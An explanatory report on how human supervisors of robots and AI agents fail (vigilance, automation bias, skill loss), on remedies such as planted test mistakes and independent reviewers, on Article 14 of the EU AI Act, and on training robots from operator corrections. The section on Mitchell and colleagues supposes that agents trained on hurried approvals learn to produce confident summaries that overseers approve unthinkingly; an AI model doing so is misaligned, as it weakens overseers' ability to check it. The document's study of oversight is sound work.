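A person supervising a robot can fail in several ways, and experiments have measured four of them fairly well. The oldest result is about attention. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps. Now and then it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last half-hour of a two-hour session.

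Eric Greenlee and colleagues found a similar decline in a simulated automated car in 2018. Their participants' only task for 40 minutes was to watch the road for hazards. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so watching a dozen robot arms with a stop button at hand is probably not restful either.

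Rare mistakes are hard to spot even when people haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage for weapons. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in 100 did.

This means reviewers can catch a smaller share of a robot's mistakes as the robot improves. If a robot makes a mistake in 10% of its proposals and the reviewer misses 16% of those, 1.6% of all proposals are mistakes that go ahead. Suppose better software cuts the robot's mistakes to 1% of proposals, and the reviewer therefore misses 30% of them. Mistakes that go ahead then fall to 0.3% of proposals, about a fifth of the earlier rate, although the robot makes only a tenth as many mistakes. The better robot is still safer,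 but a company that measured its reviewers' catch rate on the old robot would overestimate their value on the new one. The same caution applies to the 80% catch rate in the earlier comparison of full and selective review.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of those events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students with the aid followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

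The students were not trained operators. In a 2018 study closer to real supervision, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and some had received reminders to watch the road. Many had expected the car to handle the obstacle.

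An eye-tracking camera would have rated those 21 drivers as attentive, so the fact that an operator is looking at the screen is weak evidence that she would intervene.

It is less clear that automation bias explains the wrong answer in Austin, because the car did not recommend an answer. Several drivers had just passed the bus, which could have suggested that its signals were off, but there is no evidence yet that the agent noticed those drivers.

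### Arriving in the middle of a situation

A remote agent usually doesn't see a scene until a request arrives. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long people need to understand traffic they have not been watching. They showed 34 people animated clips, each 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, people placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road and judged how fast each one had been moving relative to their own car.

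Placement improved with clip length up to between 7 and 12 seconds, then levelled off. Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. So the 15 seconds allowed in the fan-out example for working out what a camera shows was no more than people need, at least when things are moving.

This supports Tesla's rule that a car must be standing still before a person takes over. It is also a reason not to judge agents mainly by how fast they answer. But a stopped school bus is a simpler scene than three lanes of moving traffic, and an agent who looked in the right place could have read the bus's signals in a second or two. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent in Austin answered too fast.

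### Losing a skill through disuse

The best evidence on lost skill comes from outside robotics. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, though many seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

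In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues raised a similar concern about doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop.

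If robot operators are like the pilots, an operator who has spent a year approving grasps can probably still move the arm. But she may find it harder to work out where the arm is and what has gone wrong, which she needs to know before she can move it usefully.

### When novices and experts step in

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied people who supervised an actual robot's software. The 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, with maps based on real ones from a search-and-rescue competition. A screen showed the robot's camera views, its status, and a 3D map with its planned route. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel, by setting a point for the robot to drive to.

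The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. The researchers had built a failure into each tunnel, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. They compared the time of each intervention with a reference time, 10 seconds after the robot became stuck. They then continued the simulation from each intervention to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

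Eleven participants were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. The novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover on its own. One of them admitted that even their later intervention might have been unnecessary if they had been more patient.

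Stepping in early did not help much. After novices intervened, the robot did not explore significantly more of the tunnel than it would have alone, but it did after the other two groups intervened. The direction in which people sent the robot seems to have mattered. The experienced operators sent it away from the trouble, whereas in one tunnel others sent it into the narrow passage. In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble there until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few people noticed.

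The novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, close to the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the middle group's 4.2, but only 19 people answered this question. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice trouble themselves. The preference looked stronger among novices, but expertise had no statistically significant effect on it.

The study included only five experienced operators, and the differences between groups are less certain than the published probabilities imply. The analysis appears to treat the 27 people's 108 interventions as independent results, but one person's four decisions tend to be alike, because a cautious person is cautious each time. The evidence about expertise is therefore closer to 27 independent results than to 108.

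The design also prevented most of the failures described above, because participants knew the robot would probably need help and each session was fairly short. The study is useful for understanding people's judgement when they are already paying attention, which is only part of what a supervisor needs.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it does. The paper is about AI agents that use software, rather than about robots, and it reports no experiment of its own. It builds on an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they are needed.

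They say agents worsen the problem because they produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention, and over time they lose the knowledge they need to judge the steps. If developers train the agent on these hurried approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve without much thought, which would weaken oversight further.

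The training loop is a plausible hypothesis that nobody has yet demonstrated from start to finish. Parts of it rest on measurements, and the rest is inference. Researchers have observed experienced programmers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and people taking fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were not overseeing anything. No experiment that Mitchell and colleagues describe follows the same overseers for months to see whether they catch fewer mistakes.

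Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, so its overseer has to follow a plan while it is under way. This distinction is fair, and it applies even more strongly to a robot holding a carton. But their slogan that "oversight degrades the overseer" is too broad. A remote operator who answers hundreds of questions a day about driverless cars could get better at answering them, though she gets no practice at driving. Whether she becomes less able to handle an emergency depends on which of these skills it requires.

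### Better views and better questions

Showing the operator the raw camera picture as well as the software's interpretation of it lets her spot a misplaced outline, but doesn't make her look for one. Having the correct information in view wasn't enough for Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges but still followed the aid, or for Victor's drivers, who could see the obstacle through the windscreen.

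The evidence is better for having people decide before they see the machine's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. People liked the designs less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Operators who have to use such a system all day may try to bypass it.

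For a robot that asks questions, this means wording them without hinting at the expected answer. The question in Austin also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have meant that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. A clearer version would ask what the lights and stop arms were doing, and offer "flashing or extended", "off and folded", and "can't tell". If the agent chose "can't tell", the car would stay where it was. This would be easy to try, although no published test shows that it would have prevented the error.

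### Planting mistakes on purpose

A company can slip known mistakes into an operator's work to measure how many she catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries* and suggest treating a missed one as a sign that she needs a break or more training. Airports have long done something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Planted mistakes could also help people catch real ones, because they make mistakes less rare. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones. Those experiments used luggage images, so the size of the benefit for people reviewing robot proposals is unknown.

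Measuring an operator's catch rate precisely takes many planted mistakes. If she catches 16 of 20, her true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the real ones. An operator who catches every carton with its top torn off may still miss a small tear near the gripper, and her score won't reflect this.

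The software must keep planted test cases from reaching the robot, since approving a deliberately bad grasp would otherwise move a real arm. Waymo could send agents recorded scenes of school buses and discard their answers, though cars that actually need help would wait somewhat longer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may start using the scores to judge staff. Operators would then have a reason to concentrate on spotting the tests.

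### Second reviewers, and why their errors must be independent

If two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes, the share that both miss is usually more than 4% (20% of 20%), because some mistakes are hard for everyone to catch. It would be 4% only if the second reviewer were just as likely to catch the mistakes the first one missed as any others.

Suppose a fifth of the robot's mistakes are hard to see:

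| Mistakes | Share of all mistakes | One reviewer misses | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard to see | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but together they miss 13%, more than three times the 4% that the simple multiplication predicts. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*,

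*chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

This gives 4% with no correlation and 20% when the correlation is perfect and the second reviewer adds nothing. In the table, *r* is about 0.56.

A person who checks a robot's work through the robot's own camera may miss the same things it does. Glare that hides a tear from the software will probably hide it from the operator too. When a driverless car asks a remote agent about something it can't make out, it is selecting cases where the picture is poor, so the agent's usual accuracy may be a bad guide to her accuracy on these questions.

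An experiment from 2000 suggests that adding a second person does little to catch more mistakes. Skitka and colleagues gave the flight task to individuals and to pairs who worked side by side with the same aid. The pairs were just as likely as the individuals to miss events that the aid had not announced and to follow its wrong recommendations. Two reviewers who answered without seeing each other's answers might do better, but they would still see the same picture.

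Information from a different source would probably help more than a second person checking. Koopman suggests using online services that publish the positions of school buses to keep robotaxis away from the buses. A car could also use these services to check an agent's answer. They might be wrong too, but glare on the car's camera wouldn't affect them. If an agent answered "No" while a tracker showed a bus at one of its stops, the car could stay stopped.

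### Breaks, rotation and practice

To reduce lapses of attention, Mackworth also had people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and their performance held up. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, in addition to lunch, and keeps their phones out of reach. They work for longer stretches than Mackworth's subjects did, but his half-hour limit may be too strict for them because answering questions gives them more to do than watching a pointer. The limit is better suited to the operator who watches a dozen robot arms and hardly ever needs to act.

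Rotating people between tasks has less direct evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend alternating between work with and without AI, which should rest people's attention and maintain their skills, but they don't test this. In a warehouse, the operator could drive the arm herself for an hour a week.

Skitka's study of pairs also tested training about automation bias, which reduced how often people followed a wrong recommendation but not how often they missed events that the aid did not announce. This suggests that a warning about bias is useful for an operator at an approval gate, but less useful for one who has to notice trouble unprompted. Casner's pilots had kept their hand skills better than their ability to work out what was going on, which suggests that operators should practise taking over an arm in an unfamiliar state, with a fault they have to find. May Mobility does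 something similar by turning badly handled sessions into simulations for its staff.

Of these remedies, experiments most clearly support giving people breaks and having them decide before they see the machine's advice. Planted mistakes are worth adopting mainly because a company could use them to test whether any of the others work on its own robots.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

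The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that address these human failures directly. Under Article 14, companies must design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
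- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Another article obliges the organisation that uses the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the management of critical infrastructure, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which would include most robots.

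The Act has no separate category for robots. Under the text adopted in 2024, an AI system in a machine or medical device is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A surgical robot that chose its own cuts would very probably be high-risk. The carton arm might not be, if conventional software enforced its limits on speed and force and the AI only decided where cartons went. The negotiations in 2026 also dealt with the overlap between the Act and the EU's machinery rules, so a manufacturer would need to check which now governs its robot. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle-approval law. Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

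Even where it applies, Article 14 sets no minimum for how many mistakes the overseer must catch. A company could provide a stop button, a trained operator and a warning about automation bias, and the operator might still miss 30% of the rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such rules in general for describing what overseers should be able to do without establishing whether people can do it.

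Article 14 is stricter when AI is used to identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. The article has no such requirement for a robot's actions.

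## Training robots on operators' corrections

When the operator steps in to handle a torn carton, engineers can record what she does and train the arm's policy on it. The arm may then handle the next torn carton by itself. These training methods work, but their results only partly support the hope of many people in robotics that operators will gradually make themselves unnecessary this way.

### Why copying a person isn't enough

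The simplest way to train a policy is *behavioural cloning*. A person demonstrates a task many times, and the policy learns to predict what she does in each situation. A careful demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so her recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the policy moves the gripper 2 cm too far left, the cameras may show a view that appears in no demonstration. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the gripper even further from the demonstrated situations.

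Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how badly this can go. Suppose a job has *T* steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* in the situations the demonstrator visited. The expected number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the job's length:

*mistakes after copying: up to T² × ε*

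If *ε* instead describes the situations the policy gets itself into, the growth can be much slower:

*extra cost after training on those situations: up to u × T × ε*

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and stays in control. It is small if she can correct the mistake in a few steps. If she can't undo the mistake, as when the robot breaks a jar, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

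For example, suppose a lift takes 100 steps and the policy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000. If the arm recovered from each mistake at once, it would make 0.1 mistakes per lift on average. If the first mistake made every later step wrong too, the average would be about 5. For a lift twice as long, the averages would be 0.2 and about 19.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A person demonstrates the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings. The policy then controls the robot while the person states what she would have done at each moment. Engineers add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat the process. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in a test.

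"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" reports a test of DAgger on a kart-racing video game with a track that floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and taught the policy little about recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger with about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off.

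In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copied policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations did not show what to do right next to one. The policy learned to get unstuck once the training data included its own failures.

### Letting the person take over

DAgger is awkward for a human expert because she has to give the right action while the policy may be doing something else. In a car, she would be turning a steering wheel that doesn't control the car, and she would probably steer less well without feeling the effect of each turn. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car to collect her answers is also dangerous.

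Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) introduced *HG-DAgger*, a human-gated version of DAgger. The policy drives until the person thinks the car is getting into danger. She then has full control until she hands it back, and the software records only her recovery.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave around. All the methods started from 10,000 recorded actions and then had five rounds of further training. In a small test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the copied policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They warn that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

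The researchers also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's uncertainty. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers measured how much the networks' outputs differed when a person took over. The threshold was the average difference over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it.

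HG-DAgger depends on a person who watches the robot constantly and reacts quickly. Its developers consider it unsuitable where a person can't do this, which would rule it out for an operator supervising a dozen robot arms.

### Letting the robot request a takeover

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) made the method robot-gated: the robot requests a takeover when a situation is novel or risky. The software again detects novelty from disagreement among several networks. It classes a situation as risky when another network estimates that the robot has a low chance of finishing the task. Risky situations can be familiar but hard, such as when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over.

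The designers choose a budget for takeovers, such as 1% of all steps, instead of setting the thresholds by hand. The software then sets each threshold at the level that 1% of past situations exceeded. With two triggers, the total number of takeovers can be higher than the budget. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a takeover in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

A takeover ends only when the robot's choice is close to the operator's and the risk is below its usual level. This stricter rule stops control from switching back and forth between the robot and the operator.

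In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. The first two columns of numbers cover training, and the last gives the results after training, when no human could help.

| Method | Takeovers per successful run | Human actions per successful run | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 24 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
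| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but the operator had to do more than twice as much steering as with HG-DAgger. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more human data rather than from better-timed requests. Whether it is less work for her depends on how much each switch costs:

*burden = takeovers × (cost of a switch + actions per takeover)*

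With the table's figures, the burdens are equal when one switch burdens the operator as much as 38 actions, or just under four seconds of control at an assumed ten actions a second. A remote operator who has to work out an unfamiliar scene probably needs longer to switch, so she would be better off with fewer, longer takeovers. The formula leaves out the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires.

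Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, people also had time to play a memory game between the robots' requests for help, whereas with HG-DAgger they only watched the robots. In another test, a physical surgical robot laid a cable around four pegs. It succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials after training with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger, too small a difference to show which method is better. With help available, the robot succeeded in every trial with both methods.

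*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) applied this kind of training during everyday operation. A person watches the robot work and steps in to make sure the job gets done. The system, Sirius, regularly retrains the policy and weights data from the person and the robot differently. Corrections are collected while the robot does useful work, but someone still has to watch it. The researchers left detecting errors without constant supervision to future work.

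### What each kind of correction teaches

An operator's takeover gives the policy an example of a good movement from a bad position, which ordinary demonstrations seldom include. The moments just before the takeover show that the robot was doing something wrong, but not what it should have done instead. If engineers train on the whole recording as a good example, the robot may learn to make the mistake and then recover from it.

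Engineers have to decide where the mistake began before an operator takes over. If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react and the policy chooses ten movements a second, at least the last 15 movements before the takeover are suspect. Engineers need to remove enough movements from the training data to keep the policy from learning the mistake, without discarding good work. The removed movements can still help train a failure detector.

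An operator does not need to take over when the robot's movement is nearly right. In CR-DAgger, which Xiaomeng Xu and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2025, a person pushes gently on the arm while the robot's policy keeps running. A second policy, which also uses the measured contact force, learns the difference between the original movement and the corrected one and adds it to the original policy's commands. This suits tasks such as fitting a belt around pulleys, where the path is roughly right but the arm presses at a bad angle. However, the person has to stand beside the arm, and a remote operator would have to make the same small corrections over a delayed connection.

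Sometimes a robot chooses the wrong movement even though it can make the right one. *Yell At Your Robot*, by Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues (2024), lets people correct these mistakes by speaking. An upper policy chooses an instruction in words, and a lower policy turns it into movement. If a person says "move a little to the left", that immediately replaces the upper policy's instruction. The researchers later train the upper policy on these corrections so that it gives the same instruction by itself. The lower policy doesn't change, so telling the arm to lift from the side has no effect if it has never learned that movement.

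The surgical robot SRT-H, which clipped and cut the pig gallbladders, uses the same two layers. Its upper policy can issue either the next step of the operation or a correction, such as moving one arm left. A surgeon can use speech to correct the robot without taking over the instruments, but speech is a poor way to describe how hard to pull on tissue.

| What goes wrong | Most useful correction |
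|---|---|
| The arm has never learned to lift from the side | A takeover that shows the whole movement |
| The arm lifts from the side but squeezes the carton slightly | A small adjustment during the lift |
| The arm can use the side table but picks the belt | A spoken correction |
| The arm does not detect trouble until the carton falls | The moments before past takeovers, to train a detector |

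### Reinforcement learning with an operator

A policy that only copies an operator also copies her hesitations, and it is unlikely to become much faster than she is. With *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries different movements and more often repeats those that lead to success. But a robot practising alone may go for hours without succeeding. An operator can intervene to bring it close to success, which gives it something to learn from.

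HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2024, combines operators' corrections with reinforcement learning. The operator gives a few demonstrations, then intervenes while the robot practises. A neural network provides the reward by recognising success in the camera images. The robots learned to insert memory modules into a motherboard, fit a car dashboard and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on the real robot, and success rates were close to 100%.

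Luo and colleagues report that, on average, their robots succeeded twice as often as those trained with earlier methods and moved 1.8 times as fast. Operators also intervened less as training went on. This is the best evidence that corrections can remove the need for an operator. However, each policy learned only one task at one workstation, which is far easier than learning to handle the varied cartons in a warehouse.

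In November 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a large vision-language-action model, π*0.6. The company trained the model on demonstrations, teleoperators' corrections and the robot's own attempts. A second network estimates how far the robot is from finishing the task. The software labels an action as good if it brings the robot closer to success than expected or if it is an operator's correction. The model learns from both good and bad actions, along with their labels, and during real work the software prompts it to produce only good ones. It can therefore learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them.

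The company tested the model on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration, a robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is impressive for such a task, but two hours is a short time to measure reliability, since a robot that needed help every 40 minutes on average would still have about a 5% chance of working for two hours without it.

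Work in 2026 has mostly tried to train many robots at once on operators' corrections. According to *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two systems, SOP and *Learning While Deploying*, continuously send experience and human interventions from a whole fleet to one central learner. Another system, *ROVE*, handles imperfect interventions and prioritises the most valuable behaviour in each recording.

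### Two people and twelve robots

HELP is about saving human effort. Zhai and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, have two people supervise twelve robots. The *teleoperator* sits in one place with a virtual-reality headset, and their only job is to take over robots. The *floor operator* walks among the robots, watches them work and puts objects back in place after each attempt.

The researchers divided the work this way because good teleoperation takes weeks or months to learn. To put a test tube into a rack, for example, the teleoperator has to slow down and lift the tube high enough to clear the hole. A floor operator needs less of this skill but learns where the policy tends to fail. She can then set up those situations so that the teleoperator can record more recoveries.

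A takeover starts when the floor operator presses a key on a portable keyboard or when software predicts that a robot needs help. The robot discards its planned movements and waits. The system notifies the teleoperator and sends the robot's camera feed to her headset. She takes control of the arm once her connection is ready. After the attempt, the robot locks itself so that the floor operator can safely reset the scene.

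The prediction software learned from the floor operator's key presses, with ordinary moments as examples of when she didn't need to take over. It may therefore also learn to miss the problems she misses. If she never notices that a beaker is starting to tilt, the tilt will count as normal in the training data.

HELP also trains on the robots' own work. A model called VLAC-CUT divides each recording into progress, recovery, idling and movements that lead to failure, and the software keeps only progress and recovery. Zhai and colleagues found no reliable way to use the failures as negative examples with their training method, which only copies actions. The labels in π*0.6 are better suited to learning from failures.

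The researchers tested HELP on four laboratory tasks: putting a beaker in a refrigerator, loading a plate into a reader, moving four test tubes between racks, and placing a stir bar and beaker on a stirrer. The stirrer task had one round of training and the others had two. In each round, the researchers also trained a comparison policy from the same starting point, using the same human corrections but nothing the robots had done on their own.

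| Task | Recorded recoveries | Success at the start | Final round, corrections only | Final round, HELP | Successes per hour, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 443 | 20% | 60% | 80% | 10 → 42 |
| Plate reader | 302 | 30% | 60% | 90% | 13 → 42 |
| Test tubes | 652 | 35% | 70% | 95% | 14 → 37 |
| Stirrer | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% | 66 → 112 |

In the first round, the robots became more successful at all three of the two-round tasks but also slower. In the refrigerator task, for example, the average time rose from 72 to 85 seconds. The robots had learned to recover from mistakes but still made them. By the second round they produced more clean runs to learn from, and the average time fell to 67 seconds.

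The gains are large, but less certain than they may look in the table. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials each. If so, a result of 90% would be compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The HELP policies also had more training data than the comparison policies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from cutting the recordings and how much from having more of them.

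VLAC-CUT is better at recognising progress than at recognising steps backwards. It scored 39 out of 100 when ranking moments by how likely they were to be steps backwards. The next-best model scored 22, but a score of 39 probably still means that some bad movements stay in the training data.

The hourly figures also need care, because nearly all of them match the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts that fit into an hour, with no time between attempts. A real robot has to wait for the floor operator to reset the scene. If all twelve robots did the refrigerator task without pausing, one of them would finish about every six seconds. Nobody can empty a refrigerator, close it and put the beaker back that fast, so the robots would spend much of the day waiting. For this kind of training, resetting the scene could easily limit the fleet more than teleoperation does.

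Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as improvement per unit of labour and time, but in their comparison they count recoveries, not hours. Their case for specialised roles is sensible, since a teleoperator can't operate one robot while walking to another. But they don't compare this division of labour with an alternative, such as two people who both do everything, so the results show that the training worked with specialised roles but not that these roles were better than other arrangements.

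### Choosing which robot to help

A floor operator can decide by eye which of twelve robots needs help most, but with a hundred robots, software has to decide. In the queues for driverless cars, the main concern was how long each car waited. When robots also learn from the help, a correction to one robot can improve the policy that all of them share.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem with several robots and several remote people. Their methods give each robot a priority and assign people to the robots with the highest priority. The researchers judged the results by *return on human effort*, roughly how much the fleet achieves for the help it receives. In a simulation with 100 robots, their method had up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. This was the largest difference they found, so a company shouldn't expect it as a typical gain. They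 also ran a small physical test with four robot arms and two remote people.

The robot that most urgently needs help is not always the one whose correction would most improve the policy. Suppose one arm is stuck because a strap has caught on its elbow, which happens once a year, while another pauses over a torn carton. Freeing the first arm would put one robot back to work. If 1% of cartons are torn and the fleet handles 6,000 cartons an hour, a correction that trained the policy to handle torn cartons could prevent up to 60 requests an hour. A good rule would still put a robot that is about to hurt someone ahead of both.

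### Why the last mistakes are the hardest to remove

There is good evidence that robots need fewer corrections as they train on them. In the final round of HG-DAgger, the researchers collected fewer corrections than planned because the policy could avoid danger without them. HIL-SERL's operators also had less to do as training went on. The optimistic view goes further and holds that, because each correction removes a mistake, the robot will eventually need none.

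But this progress also reduces the supply of training data. HELP used roughly 200 recoveries per task in a typical round. If robots need a correction in 10% of attempts, collecting 200 takes 2,000 attempts, or a little over 3 hours for twelve robots that each make 50 attempts an hour. If they need one in 0.1% of attempts, it takes 200,000 attempts, or about 333 hours. The rare failures are also likely to have many different causes, so 200 recoveries may include only a few examples of each.

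The floor operator in HELP can partly work around this by deliberately setting up difficult scenes, such as one with a torn carton. She can only do this for failures she already knows about.

### When operators correct the same mistake differently

When a carton slips, one operator may put it down and grip it again, while another supports it from below. Both methods work, but a simple policy that averages them may do neither properly. Newer policies reduce this problem because they can learn several movements for the same situation, though they still need enough examples of each.

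A single operator can be inconsistent too. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on memory as well as on what is in front of them, so they may respond differently to the same situation. An operator who watched a carton slip a minute ago may grip the next one more firmly, but a policy that receives only the current image has no record of the slip.

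HELP reduces variation in the recordings by training a specialist with consistent habits. This makes the recordings easier to learn from, but the robots also learn the specialist's bad habits. It would be useful for another skilled operator to review some of her recoveries before they go into the training data.

### New places and worn parts

A policy that needs few corrections in one warehouse may need many in the next, with different lighting, cartons and shelves. Broad training data can reduce this problem, as it did in Figure's home tests, but has not removed it. A company that keeps opening new sites could therefore need the same number of operators even if each site needed fewer corrections over time.

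Training on data from the new site can also make the policy worse at what it has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. To counter this, HELP mixed new corrections, good stretches of the robots' own work and older data in roughly equal parts in its main experiments. Engineers therefore have to keep the old recordings and test the new policy at the old sites, or a correction in one warehouse may cause a mistake in another.

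Robot hardware also changes gradually, and *Physical AI* treats learning from operation without concealing those changes as a separate problem. If the rubber on a gripper wears down, the operator will correct the resulting slips, and the policy may learn to squeeze harder. She will then make fewer corrections, even though the rubber still needs replacing.

### Fewer interventions can mean less attention

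The intervention rate can fall because the robot has improved or because the operator is missing more of its mistakes. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 10 of every 1,000 jobs, and its operator at first catches nine of them. If she grows used to the robot and catches only seven, the intervention rate falls by 22%, although the robot is no better and three bad jobs now get through instead of one.

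This can also spoil the training data. If the software treats every job without an intervention as a good example, the missed mistakes become demonstrations. VLAC-CUT offers some protection because it examines the recording itself. Auditing a random sample of finished jobs would help too.

The remaining operators will also be out of practice, and they will mostly handle situations that are new to both them and the policy. A company might therefore need fewer but better operators.

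### Intervention rates over several years

Laboratory studies usually last hours or weeks, so they can't show what happens to a fleet over several years. Companies with deployed robots could show this, but they publish very little about how often people step in.

The longest public record comes from self-driving cars in California, where companies that test with a safety driver must report every *disengagement*, meaning each time the driver takes over for safety reasons or the software gives up control. The Google project that became Waymo had one about every 1,244 miles in its first report, which ran to November 2015. The figure rose to about 29,945 miles in 2020, then fell to about 7,965 in 2021.

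Waymo was expanding its testing in San Francisco at the time, and the city's dense streets are a likely reason for the drop. Because this driving was harder, the drop does not necessarily mean the cars had become worse. Companies also have some freedom to choose which takeovers they report, and the improvement before 2021 came from new sensors and software as well as from studying takeovers. The figures are therefore weak evidence about any particular training method, but they show that a robot's need for human help can rise again after years of decline.

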